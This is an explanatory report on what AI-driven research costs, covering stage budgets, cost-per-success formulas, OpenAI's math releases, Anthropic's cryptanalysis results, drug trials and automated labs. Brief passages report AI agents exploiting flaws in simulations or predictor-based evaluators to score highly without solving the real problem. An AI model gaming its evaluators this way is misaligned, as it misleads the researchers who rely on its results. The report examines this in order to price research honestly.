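# The costs of AI-driven research: computation, experiments, researchers and interpretation

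## What a research project spends money and time on

In AI-driven research, artificial intelligence systems do a large share of the work researchers used to do themselves, such as reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, writing software, analysing data and, in a few laboratories, directing robots. Many of these systems are agents, which are given a goal and some tools and then work through many steps with little supervision. The price of running a trained model, called its inference cost, has fallen steeply. According to *The second half of harness design* (2026), a model about as able as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The same paper cites a project to replicate 193 cancer-biology experiments. Replicating a paper cost $52,574 on average and took 197 weeks.

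Ordinary accounts sort research spending by what the money buys, which is of limited help in estimating what AI-driven research will cost. US universities spent $117.6 billion on research in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Imputed amounts for higher education R&D expenditures, by type of cost*. That included $51.5 billion for pay, $26.2 billion for indirect costs, $3.6 billion for large equipment and about $0.25 billion for software. But one salary can cover both thinking of hypotheses and preparing samples, and AI changes the cost of those two activities by very different amounts. An estimator therefore needs the spending sorted by stage of research.

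### The stages of a project

Most projects pass through six stages.

1. Choosing a question: deciding which problem deserves the money and the effort.
2. Generating candidates. A candidate is a possible answer that nobody has tested yet, such as a proof, a program, a molecule or a hypothesis.
3. Designing a test, which includes choosing or building the evaluator, whatever will score or check the candidates. An evaluator can be a program, a simulation, a laboratory assay or a person.
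4. Running the test.
5. Interpreting the result: deciding whether it is an error, noise or a real effect.
6. Getting the result accepted and used, by referees, regulators, other researchers or customers.

Real projects return to earlier steps. A failed experiment can expose a flaw in the test, and a surprising result can send the team back to the literature, as *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) notes about a similar list.

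The most expensive stage of research differs from field to field. *MatHarness* (2026) describes an AI system that plans, runs and writes up computational studies of materials. Its language-model calls cost at most a few tens of dollars for a whole study, while the quantum-mechanical simulations took 100 to 1,000 or more hours on graphics processors. Running the test was the main expense even though it involved no physical samples. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared 912 AI-written economics papers with human work and attributed about 71% of the gap in quality to the ideas and 29% to the execution. Only seven of the AI papers beat the median human paper on both. The gap lay mostly in choosing the question, a stage that barely appears in any budget. The study dates from April 2026, and newer models may well do better.

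### Fixed cost, marginal cost and elapsed time

Each stage of a project has a fixed cost, a marginal cost and an elapsed time. The project pays the fixed cost once, however many attempts follow, as with the £81 million for Britain's Materials Innovation Factory. Marginal cost is the cost of one more attempt or experiment. Elapsed time is the calendar time from start to finish.

Estimates based only on the marginal cost of an attempt are usually too low, because most attempts fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and allowed $300 for each attempt. About 3% of attempts succeeded, so a solved problem cost roughly $300 ÷ 0.03, or $10,000. This excludes the cost of selecting the problems and preparing them for a formal check, which is the same however many attempts the system makes.

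Spending more money shortens a project only where work can run in parallel. A thousand copies of an agent can look for proofs at once, and a drug company can recruit patients at more hospitals, but a two-year follow-up takes two years however much the company spends. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes the same point about laboratories run by robots, where cell lines still need time to grow and reactions to complete.

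A project's budget and schedule can have different bottlenecks, meaning stages that limit the whole when the other stages improve. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses trial contracts and regulatory records for 2000 to 2018 to estimate what companies spend on developing a drug. Excluding failures, a company spends about $132 million on one successful drug before approval, over about 117 months. Phase 3, the large patient trials that come last before approval, takes 68% of the money but only 22% of the time, measured from the start of one stage to the start of the next because stages overlap. Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, takes 2% of the money and 14% of the time. Laboratory and animal work before the first human trial takes the most time, 27%, but only 9% of the money,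 so a company trying to finish sooner would look there first, while one trying to spend less would look at phase 3.

### Two ledgers: a theorem and a drug

A theorem and a drug molecule sit near opposite ends of the range. The theorem's evaluator is Lean, a programming language that works as a proof checker. Its small core program, the kernel, verifies a proof step by step. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete accounts for a public service that finds Lean proofs. The final wait is for a journal's decision. At the London Mathematical Society's Journal, the time from submission to acceptance fell from 321 days to 265, according to the society's *BLMS and JLMS*.

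| Stage | Theorem checked in Lean | New drug molecule | What AI makes cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | A mathematician's judgment | Choice of disease and biological target | Suggestions, in both |
| Generating candidates | $0.17 per competition problem; about $10,000 per open problem solved | Part of a non-clinical stage costing $11.8 million and 31 months | Most of the work for the theorem; the design work for the drug |
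| Designing the test | Writing the statement in Lean, once per problem | Animal studies, doses and trial plans | Drafting, in both |
| Running the test | About 9% of the computer time of a search | Three trial phases: $117 million and 70 months | The theorem's test only |
| Interpreting the result | Confirming that the formal statement is the intended one | Weighing benefit against harm in patients | Some of the analysis, in both |
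| Acceptance and use | 265 days at one journal | $2.6 million fee and 16 months of FDA review | Little, in either |

The seventeen-cent figure comes from a test in which Ganguly and colleagues ran their service on 672 problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition, and proved 670. They counted every failed run and priced the computing at a commercial provider's off-peak rates, since they had access to a research supercomputer. The median solved problem took 59 minutes. Across their tests, the language model accounted for about 86% of the running time, so checking was never the bottleneck. When the model submits a proof, a separate program rebuilds the user's original file, confirms that the theorem and every definition it relies on are unchanged, rejects gaps and unapproved axioms, and replays the proof in the kernel. This pass-or-fail check replaces most of the interpretation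 that results in other fields require.

Open problems cost more, though still little compared with a researcher's salary. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000, a figure they call very rough. That figure covers only the successes. There were nearly eleven attempts for every result, so if each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result rises to about $1,100 to $11,000. The top of that range is close to the Erdős figure, which is some reassurance, given that the two estimates involve different models and problems.

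Most of the theorem's remaining cost is people's time. Lean verifies that a proof proves the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement expresses the original problem. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet done this for the collection. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs. When Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, a mathematician at Aarhus University identified suitable problems, validated the solutions and helped write the proofs in ordinary language. Journal review then adds most of a year, but other mathematicians can build on a checked proof during that time, whereas a company cannot sell a drug while it is under review.

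In drug development, AI is used mainly in the non-clinical stage, which costs $11.8 million per molecule. Only 8.5% of the molecules that enter this stage reach the market, so the non-clinical cost per approved drug covers about twelve candidates and comes to some $139 million. Phase 3 costs far more per trial programme, but more than half of the drugs that enter it win approval, so its cost per approved drug is not much higher, at about $154 million.

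Time adds to the cost of a drug because the money a company ties up in it could have earned a return elsewhere. Sertkaya and colleagues put this cost of capital at 11% a year after inflation. At that rate, compounded continuously, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as three dollars. With post-approval studies included, the cost of a drug rises from $172.7 million in cash to $515.8 million when failures are counted, and to $879.3 million when the cost of capital is added. The non-clinical share rises from 7% to 27% and then to 40%. The best argument for spending on AI in drug discovery is that the early years matter much more economically than their cash cost suggests, as Sertkaya and Berger (2024) conclude in *Drug Development*, the longer government report behind these figures.

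It rests on the least reliable of the cost figures, the non-clinical cost per candidate. No published data exist on this cost, so Sertkaya and Berger set it at 44.6% of clinical cost, a ratio from an earlier study based on data that companies supplied anonymously. The duration is also uncertain. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* repeats an older estimate of 4.5 years for discovery and one year for preclinical testing, together about twice the 31 months in the table.

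If AI made the whole non-clinical stage free and instantaneous, including animal tests, the time to approval would fall from 117 months to 86, and the expected cash cost per approved drug would fall by 27%. These are rough upper limits on the savings from that stage. Larger savings would have to come from drug candidates that fail less often in patients, or from changes to the trials themselves.

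### Where scarcity moves when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, generalises from cases like these. He supposes that AI can do almost all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and asks what would then limit science. One more hypothesis or analysis would cost very little compared with the experiment needed to test it. He calls this a scarcity inversion and names four things that would stay scarce.

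Selection is the choice of which plausible proposals deserve further effort. A program first decides where to use its computing, and a mistake wastes some of it. A facility later decides which proposals to admit, when a mistake wastes instrument time that nobody can recover. Physical access covers the instruments and the work around them, such as preparing specimens and passing safety reviews. DeBardeleben uses "validation" to mean working out which claims the evidence supports, and how firmly, which overlaps with the stage of interpretation above. Institutional choice is the decision to act on a result or accept a risk, and it needs a person or body that can answer for the consequences. DeBardeleben says an agent may operate the equipment, but the institution remains responsible.

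He illustrates the argument with an imagined search for a material that survives extreme conditions. Agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The programme chooses six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. If generating compositions became a hundred times cheaper, the agents could propose a million, and the two that fit the schedule might be better, but there would still be room for only two.

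That last possibility leads to an objection that DeBardeleben raises himself. Selection and validation both involve reasoning, so capable agents should make them cheaper along with everything else. He accepts that agents can improve the analysis, but replies that some tasks depend on things reasoning cannot supply, such as measurements that nobody has made, or authority and public legitimacy, which have to come from an institution.

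Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, consider two ways a machine might make up for a missing measurement. The first is to mine existing data, such as health records. These data show what occurred together under past conditions, but without further assumptions they cannot establish what a new treatment would cause. The second is simulation, which lets a researcher intervene and watch the effect. However, many simulations are crude approximations, and AI agents are good at finding flaws in them that let the agents score highly without solving the real problem. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using both as filters before an experiment, not as replacements for one.

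Google DeepMind's essay describes how the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that had not seen the unpublished result, ranked the same explanation first among five within two days. The hypothesis might have saved the team years, but when it arrived, people could tell it from the other four only because the team had already done the experiments.

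Better reasoning can reduce the number of measurements a project needs. Google DeepMind describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, in which Stanford researcher Gary Peltz picked two candidates and the company's AI tool, Co-Scientist, picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Two successes in three would make selection much cheaper if that rate held up, but five drugs are a tiny sample and the account comes from the tool's developer.

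Checking is also getting cheaper in some areas. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), reports that many colleagues now run drafts past an AI model before posting them. A search for counterexamples found a major error in about 6% of 656 mathematics preprints from before August 2026 and in 1.5% of 137 from August and September. The later figure represents only two papers, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI review caused the drop, but a drop is what we would expect if the objection were right.

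An estimator should therefore expect more of the inversion in some fields than in others. Mathematics doesn't lack measurements, so the reply applies there only to the human work of choosing problems and absorbing results. Some physical measurements have become cheap. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude. DeBardeleben's argument is strongest in clinical medicine, since trials need volunteers, who are limited in number. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI could make this shortage worse. The more precisely a treatment targets one kind of patient, the fewer such patients there are to recruit, and the longer the trial takes to fill.

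## Pricing a computational search

A search that runs entirely on a computer is the easiest kind of research to price. It needs no patients, samples or instrument time, and a program can often score a candidate moments after a model has written it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. To price a computational search, an estimator needs four numbers: the cost of an attempt, the cost of a check, the share of attempts that succeed, and the cost of building the evaluator.

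### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Google DeepMind's FunSearch set the pattern for much of this work. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to try them all, so FunSearch runs a loop that searches for a short program that builds a large set.

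1. Set up. A researcher writes the evaluator and a starting program. For cap sets the starting program adds points one at a time in order of priority, skipping any point that would break the rule. The search changes only the function that assigns the priorities.
2. Propose. The system picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and asks a language model to write an improved version.
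3. Score. The evaluator runs the new program. The system discards it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or gives an invalid answer.
4. Keep the best. Valid programs go into a database, and the better ones have a higher chance of appearing in later prompts.
5. Vary. The database holds several separate populations, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. From time to time the system deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a strong program in one of the others.
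6. Repeat. The published results took about a million programs.

The search found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast language model over a slower, better one because they needed so many samples. They typically ran 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators. The evaluators ran on five ordinary servers.

With 150 evaluators, a million checks take less than two hours if each check takes one second, almost five days if each takes a minute, and more than six weeks if each takes ten minutes.

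AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's later system, runs the same loop on code in any programming language. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts as a language model that mutates the better programs and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies. DeBardeleben recounts that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. This was the first improvement on the standard method for this case in 56 years.

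The software for the loop is no longer a large fixed cost. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free, open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, although the two systems had different budgets. A good evaluator is harder to get cheaply, since much of what it must rule out becomes apparent only after the search returns bad answers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

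### The expected cost of a success

Suppose a team pays F to build an evaluator and then makes N attempts. Each attempt costs a to generate and v to check, and each has a probability p of success. The team spends F + N(a + v) and can expect pN successes. Dividing the spending by the successes gives

**cost per success = (a + v) / p + F / n**

where n is the number of successes that share the evaluator, here pN.

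The last term, the evaluator's cost per problem, varies enormously between projects. An evaluator that takes $50,000 of an expert's time to build adds that full amount to the cost of a solution if it is used for only one problem, which may be several times the cost of the search. If it is used for fifty problems, it adds $1,000 to each. Lean can be used for any theorem that can be stated in it, so its own development cost hardly matters to a new project.

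Some costs, such as writing a paper, arise only after an apparent success. An estimator should add these once per success, without dividing them by p. Human checking is often one of these costs, since people usually read only the candidates that have passed an automatic test. But if only half of those candidates are right, the cost of each real success includes two readings on average.

The table shows the first term of the formula for an imaginary search in which each attempt costs $100.

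| Cost of one check | 1 in 10 succeeds | 1 in 100 succeeds | 1 in 10,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| $100 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $2 million |
| $10,000 | $101,000 | $1.01 million | $101 million |

These are averages, and a team that budgets for the average will often get no successes. When successes are rare and attempts are independent, spending the expected cost of one success gives about a 63% chance of getting at least one. A 95% chance requires about three times as much.

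### OpenAI's October 2026 release

OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts is the best large case for applying the formula, because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. It made progress on 372 of about 4,000, a success rate of about 9.3%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The cost of human direction per attempt was therefore probably small.

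If failed attempts took as many hours on average as successful ones, the search took 4,000 × 3 = 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per result. This assumption matters because OpenAI has published the average only for results, and there were nearly ten failures for each one. If the typical failure ended after one hour, the figure drops to about 13 hours per result, while if it ran for ten hours, the figure rises to about 100. The second case seems at least as likely as the first, since a model can stop when it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches a limit.

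The estimate also depends on what counts as a success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as settling special cases. Counting only full solutions gives about 51 hours each, again assuming that failed attempts took as long as successful ones. They also contrast the success rate with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. At 45%, three-hour attempts would take under seven hours per result. Success rates depend on which problems are chosen, so an estimate that uses the rate from another search also assumes a similar choice of problems.

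The most important results may have cost far more than the average, so 32 hours is a poor basis for pricing a famous problem. One such result, a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had used as many as 10,000 agents for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to DeBardeleben.

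*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August, put the cost of the tokens needed to find ten results at roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the figure as up to $2,000 for each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. OpenAI's wording supports the lower figure, but Willison's point about failures applies to either figure. If the success rate was 9.3%, as in October, counting failures would raise the cost per success from $200 to about $2,150. The $2,000 also excludes the later work, in which people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and the model turned each argument into a Lean proof.

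### What checking added to the bill

By 10 October, 42% of the results in the October release had a complete proof that Lean could check. People have to check the rest. If a specialist needed 40 hours for each result, the remaining 216 or so would take more than 8,600 hours, or over four working years. The whole search took 12,000 hours of machine time. Understanding the proofs and building on them would take longer still.

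Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on the same construction. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only errors found on the first day. The case also shows that errors in such a collection are not independent. One of the most celebrated papers in the release answers the version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other results from the same release. A reviewer with limited time should start with the papers that others depend on.

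Formal proofs can be expensive to write even when checking them by computer costs almost nothing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives an extreme example. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep earlier theorem. Part of the cost is fixed, since later proofs can reuse whatever the formal version adds to the shared library.

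Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found at nearly the same search cost but with very different checking costs. The first was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme then under consideration as a US standard because it was meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model worked with one researcher, who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, and found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack cuts the work of recovering a key in the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, but larger keys remain impractical to attack.

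Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the code recovers keys for a deliberately weakened version of the scheme within hours. The second result was an attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but would still take about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it and people can check it only by analysis.

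The AES search also cost about $100,000, and the model took a week to find the attack. Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the attack was right, which brought the elapsed time to about five weeks. Anthropic estimates the human work at several hundred hours, including learning the relevant cryptography and writing the paper. At an assumed $100 an hour, 300 hours would add $30,000. Specialists might have checked the attack faster, though their time is usually harder to get.

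Both $100,000 figures are for successful searches and exclude the cost of searches that found nothing. The first AES runs failed because the model kept reporting that the task was impossible. A researcher then sent a short message saying that the model needed more encouragement. In response, the model rewrote its own instructions and looked for new ideas. That intervention took minutes and probably raised the chance of success, p, more than a large increase in computing would have.

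The HAWK figures also show why hours of AI work are a poor unit of cost. The sixty hours cost $100,000, or about $1,700 an hour, because several agents worked at once. By the rough dollar range that Leech and colleagues give for the October results, an hour of ChatGPT Pro thinking costs about $33 to $330. Estimates in hours can be compared only if they include the number of agents and the price of their tokens.

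### A run of records

Where generating and checking candidates are both cheap, a search can break records very quickly. The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of links and can reach every other point within a given number of steps. Checking a candidate is simple, since a program only has to count the links and measure the distances.

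A public table tracks the largest known network for 126 combinations of the two limits. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements between the start of 2026 and 7 October, spread over 80 of the 126 entries. He cautions that the table's history is incomplete and that the count does not show that AI caused the burst, which coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search.

At least 112 of the 192 replacements displaced a record set earlier in the same year, because only the first replacement in each entry can have displaced one from before 2026. When searching is this cheap, a new record may last only months, so anyone paying for one may want to consider whether holding the record matters or the project needs a network of a particular size.

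### Inference prices and their trend

The fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level ability between 2022 and 2024, described earlier, amounts to a halving roughly every three months.

The price per token has not collapsed for researchers who always use the best available model. The AES search produced about a billion tokens of output for roughly $100,000, or about $100 per million, including the cost of everything the model read. Leech and colleagues put a typical result in the October release at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, which implies $50 to $100 per million. Both figures are rough, but they are above the $20 per million that the much weaker GPT-3.5 cost in 2022. Researchers who use the best models get more for their money mainly because a better model succeeds more often.

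How to forecast the cost of a search depends on how often current models succeed at it. If an existing model succeeds at an acceptable rate, the estimator can assume that the same attempts will get cheaper, though token prices may not keep falling at their 2022–2024 rate. If today's models almost never succeed, the forecast depends on how much the next model raises the probability that an attempt succeeds, and past token prices are little help in predicting that.

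The choice between models also depends on the cost of checking. Suppose one model costs $10 per attempt and a better one costs $100. If checking is free, the better model has to succeed ten times as often to be worth its price. If each check costs $1,000, an attempt costs $1,010 with the first model and $1,100 with the second, so the better model has to succeed only about 9% more often. FunSearch was close to the first case, with cheap checks, a fast model and a million attempts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that their results did not depend much on which language model they used.

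### When search stops being cheap

A low success rate can make a search expensive even when each attempt is cheap. If an attempt costs $300 and one in 10,000 succeeds, each success costs $3 million on average. Low rates are also hard to measure in advance. A pilot of 100 such attempts with no success costs $30,000 and shows only that the success rate is probably below 3%, so a success will probably cost at least $10,000. It could cost a hundred times that, or the model might never succeed.

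Costly simulations have a similar effect, because the team pays to check failures as well as successes. In the materials studies described earlier, each study used 100 to 1,000 or more graphics-processor hours, which would cost at least $200 to $2,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. If one study in twenty found something useful, each success would cost at least $4,000 to $40,000, and making the model calls free would barely lower that figure. Agents that tune the code for training AI models face the same problem when each check requires a training run.

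Returns also diminish as a search goes on. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system built a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds it was still adding concepts, but the new ones no longer took it further from its starting point. At that stage a fresh start or a real test may be worth more than another round.

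The formula leaves out this effect because it treats p as constant. OpenAI's model made no progress on roughly 3,600 problems. If each of them had the same 9.3% chance on every attempt, a second pass would yield about 337 more results. If the model had instead already solved every problem it could, the second pass would take nearly 11,000 hours and yield nothing. The actual yield is presumably somewhere in between, and rerunning the model on a small random sample of the failures would be a cheap way to estimate it.

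Human insight can sometimes make a search productive again after its gains have shrunk. In a problem related to cap sets, FunSearch raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184, a small gain given that the best upper bound was 2.756. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the winning program, noticed that it treated the coordinates very symmetrically, and used that symmetry to build much larger examples. A search that returns readable programs instead of a bare list of points gives people a chance to improve the next search.

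The most misleading failures occur when a candidate solution can satisfy the evaluator without solving the problem. In mathematics the weak point is usually the formal statement, and Green notes that judging it often takes an expert. The amount of work depends on the problem. The formal statement of the zeta-function result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch between the statement and the intended result.

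Evaluators that predict a physical outcome are much more likely to give bad candidates high scores. Protein designers often score candidates with a program that predicts a protein's structure. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, warns that a search can become tuned to whatever the predictor scores highly, so that scores rise without a matching improvement in experiments. Ding cites a study of the design tool BindCraft that reported a substantial proportion of false positives when the predictor AlphaFold3 screened the candidates. Trying more candidates can make this worse because it creates more chances to find the predictor's mistakes.

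False positives add both computing and testing costs to each real success. If only one in five candidates that pass the computational screen works, each success requires, on average, finding five passing candidates and testing all five. For a protein, testing means making the molecule and measuring whether it binds.

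## Pricing physical experiments

A physical test uses up materials, occupies instruments and needs skilled people, and it often has to wait for something to grow or react. The formula for a computational search still works, but the check now usually costs far more than the attempt, and a project may spend a good deal before its first measurement. It helps to start with the price of a usable result:

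**cost per usable result = (materials + instrument time + labour) / s + (design + approval + set-up) / n**

Here s is the share of runs that give a usable measurement and n is the number of usable results. Usable results include clear findings that a candidate does not work, but not failed runs such as those with a spilled sample. Suppose a run costs $1,000 and one run in five fails, so each usable result costs $1,250. If the team also spends $10,000 on design, approval and set-up and gets 20 usable results, these fixed costs add $500 to each result, bringing it to $1,750. If one candidate in ten works, finding one that works costs an average of $17,500.

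AI has already made routine experiments cheap to design. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on molecular cloning, a routine procedure for copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells. An attempt to write a protocol cost $0.12 to $2.08 and typically took one to 14 minutes. The cheapest setting passed about 17% of the time and the most expensive about 31%. If testing each attempt at the bench costs $500, and a pass means that the protocol works there, a working protocol costs about $2,900 with the cheapest setting and $1,600 with the most expensive. Spending about $2 more on computing per attempt therefore saves about $1,300 per working protocol.

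Safety or ethics approval usually covers a protocol, so its cost is fixed as long as the experiments stay within that protocol. If an AI system proposes a new hazardous ingredient, the team may have to return to the safety committee, which can take longer than the experiment.

### Prices from a protein reaction to a clinical trial

The table gives rough prices for five kinds of test. The trial figures are based on Sertkaya and colleagues' cost estimates for one successful drug, and each covers all of that drug's trials in one phase.

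| Test | Cost | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| One small protein-making reaction | About 3 cents of ingredients | 6 to 30 hours |
| A protein's structure by X-ray crystallography | About $100,000 | Up to several years |
| Synthesis of a difficult new molecule | About $48,000 to $380,000 of labour | Three months to two years |
| Phase 1 and 2 trials of a drug, together | A little under $30 million | About 44 months |
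| Phase 3 trials of a drug | About $90 million | About 26 months |

The three cents come from *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, in which Smith, Wong and colleagues ran reactions of 20 millionths of a litre with a mixture costing well under $2,000 a litre. They tested each mixture four times and reserved part of every plate for standards and controls. A 384-well plate therefore tested only 78 mixtures, so the ingredients cost about 15 cents per mixture. That excludes plates, instruments, staff and the mark-up on a ready-made kit. One commercial kit has a list price equivalent to $800,000 per gram of protein, against a few hundred dollars for the project's own mixtures, although Smith, Wong and colleagues warn that the two prices are not directly comparable.

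Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, says that many molecules, including complex ones found in nature, can take months or years to synthesize, but doesn't give a cost. The dollar figures in the table are based on one chemist working full time at $100 an hour, and leave out materials and instruments.

Estimates of the cost of developing a drug vary widely. Tomašev and colleagues cite $2.6 billion, including the cost of capital, which is about three times the $879.3 million from Sertkaya and colleagues. Tomašev and colleagues also describe Eroom's law, a long-running trend in which the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. The rising costs of recruiting patients, monitoring them and employing administrative staff all contribute. Because the trend includes the cost of failures, it does not show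 how fast the price of a single trial is rising, but it gives no reason to assume that trials will get cheaper as computing does.

### When a prediction replaces an experiment

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known case of computation replacing an expensive measurement. In X-ray crystallography, researchers make a protein, crystallize it and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystal scatters X-rays. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind essay, says that one such experiment can take years and cost about $100,000, depending on the protein. The AlphaFold database offers 200 million predicted structures for free.

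AlphaFold saves money only on experiments that a laboratory would otherwise have run. Multiplying the two numbers gives $20 trillion, which overstates the saving because nobody would have paid for most of those experiments. Suppose a laboratory needs the structures of 20 proteins and the predictions are good enough for 15 of them. It then pays for five experiments instead of 20, and its bill falls from $2 million to $500,000. Researchers can make this split because AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction.

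The low price also depends on earlier spending. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had determined and deposited in a public archive over decades. Griffin and colleagues point to a chronic lack of data on most of the natural world. In a field without a comparable archive, someone must pay for the measurements before a model can replace them.

Knowing a protein's shape is not enough to tell how it behaves in a cell or whether a drug aimed at it will help a patient. AlphaFold removed one measurement from many projects, but not the later ones. A related Google DeepMind model, AlphaMissense, predicts whether a single-letter DNA change that alters a protein is likely to cause disease. Of 71 million possible changes, it classified 57% as likely benign and 32% as likely harmful, leaving nearly 8 million unclassified. Researchers still have to test any particular change to know what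 it does. New molecules also need testing. Coley notes that those AI systems score highest often underperform once chemists have made them.

An estimator should ask which measurement the decision depends on. If a project needs only a protein's shape, a confident prediction may reduce the cost of determining it to almost nothing. If the project depends on how tightly a drug binds, a free predicted structure may help researchers choose which drugs to test, but the laboratory still has to pay for the binding tests.

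### What automated laboratories cost and produce

When an experiment is still necessary, an automated laboratory can make each run cheaper. Robots carry out the experiments and software chooses the next ones. Google DeepMind, which is investing in such laboratories, says they are expensive to build and suit only some fields. The £81 million for Britain's Materials Innovation Factory is at the high end for a single site. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of shared facilities. Coley mentions companies in the field raising $100 million in their first funding rounds.

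A laboratory can also automate one task at a time. *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go* (Mahajan, 2026), which draws on conversations with people who build and use lab robots, separates "box robots" from "arm robots". A typical box robot is the liquid handler, which moves measured amounts of liquid between tubes and wells thousands of times, but somebody has to program it for each task. Mahajan concludes that most laboratory protocols can be automated but often aren't worth automating.

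The work by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks suited such machines. It concerned cell-free protein synthesis, in which researchers make a protein by mixing DNA with lysate (the contents of broken-open cells), salts, energy sources and other chemicals. The companies aimed to minimise the cost per gram of a fluorescent protein, which instruments can measure by its glow. Each round had five steps.

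1. GPT-5 designed plates of mixtures, using the results of earlier rounds.
2. A program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed to allow for this.
3. Software turned the accepted designs into instructions for Ginkgo's robots.
4. The robots dispensed the ingredients, incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, and measured the fluorescence.
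5. The data went back to GPT-5, which analysed them and proposed new hypotheses.

The six rounds of experiments took six months. Including runs outside the main count, the laboratory processed more than 580 plates, tested 36,000 mixtures and produced almost 150,000 data points. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous best of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the improved mixture.

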